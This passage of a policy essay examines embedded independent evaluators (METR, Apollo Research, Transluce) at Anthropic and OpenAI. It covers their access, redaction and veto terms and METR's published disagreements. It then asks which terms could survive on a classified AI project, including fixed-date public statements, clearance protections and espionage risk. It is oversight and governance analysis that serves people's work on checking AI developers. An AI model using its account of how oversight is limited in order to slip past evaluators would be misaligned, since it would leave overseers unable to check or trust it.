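Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Under older terms, Anthropic did have a veto over METR staff's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions.

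METR has already used its new access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In a separate study of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

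OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to give them more access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly what it asked for and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints.

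Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

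Employees who object gain an authorized outsider to talk to. An agreement that listed the permitted conversations would also make disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR less likely. But the rule on confirmation lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of Apollo's report if nobody else can prove it.

It is also unclear how independent the evaluators are. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. It also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. METR's willingness to publish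 a disagreement suggests that it provides some check, but publishing a disagreement is easier than stopping a project.

### Which terms could survive classification?

Evaluators on a classified project would sign the government's secrecy agreement, so officials would decide what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Congress could write such standards into law before any project began.

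| Term in the 2026 arrangements | What could happen to it on a classified project |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions | Officials would review the report, but a law could limit their grounds for cuts and set a deadline |
| OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavorable | The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment is similar, but evaluators could rarely prove a breach |
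| Assessors can say that redactions affected their conclusions | Could survive if officials approved the wording in advance |
| A board committee receives Transluce's full findings | Could survive if the recipients held clearances, and Congress could be one of them |
| Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff | Only with staff whose compartments the evaluators could enter |
| Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Could cover every model the project built |

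The last term shows how easily a small exception could undo the rest. Transluce can still publish results on OpenAI's released models, but a secret project might not release any models, so its evaluators could have excellent access and still be unable to tell the public anything.

One remedy is to require evaluators to publish a statement on fixed dates every six months, in wording that officials had approved before the work began. The evaluators would have to state whether they had seen what they needed, whether they had found a serious unresolved danger, and whether redactions had changed their public conclusions. Publishing the sentence "We found a serious unresolved danger" would not reveal a training method or military plan. It would also make an employee more credible if she could say only that she had left over safety. If a statement didn't appear, Congress and the public would know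 to ask why. Outside scientists still could not examine the evidence, so Cotra's objection to opaque judgments would still apply.

The evaluators would also need protection from the officials they were judging. An agency could end their work by withdrawing their clearances, much as Anthropic could end METR's access. A law could give them fixed terms and funding from Congress, and require the agency to show specific security grounds to an independent panel before removing anyone. The agency would still need to be able to immediately suspend an evaluator suspected of spying, but the evaluation could continue if the law required a replacement from the same organization within days.

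Evaluators do add to the risk of espionage. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May they had probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A classified project could keep its secrets off an evaluator's own network by making evaluators work on site, on the project's equipment. Six evaluators would add 2 percent to a cleared staff of 300, but they would increase the risk by more than that if they could enter every compartment, because a spy would learn more from one of them than from an ordinary engineer. The project could let each evaluator see only some compartments and allow the six to compare findings in a secure room. It could also deny them access to the weights and the full training recipe unless a particular test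 required it.
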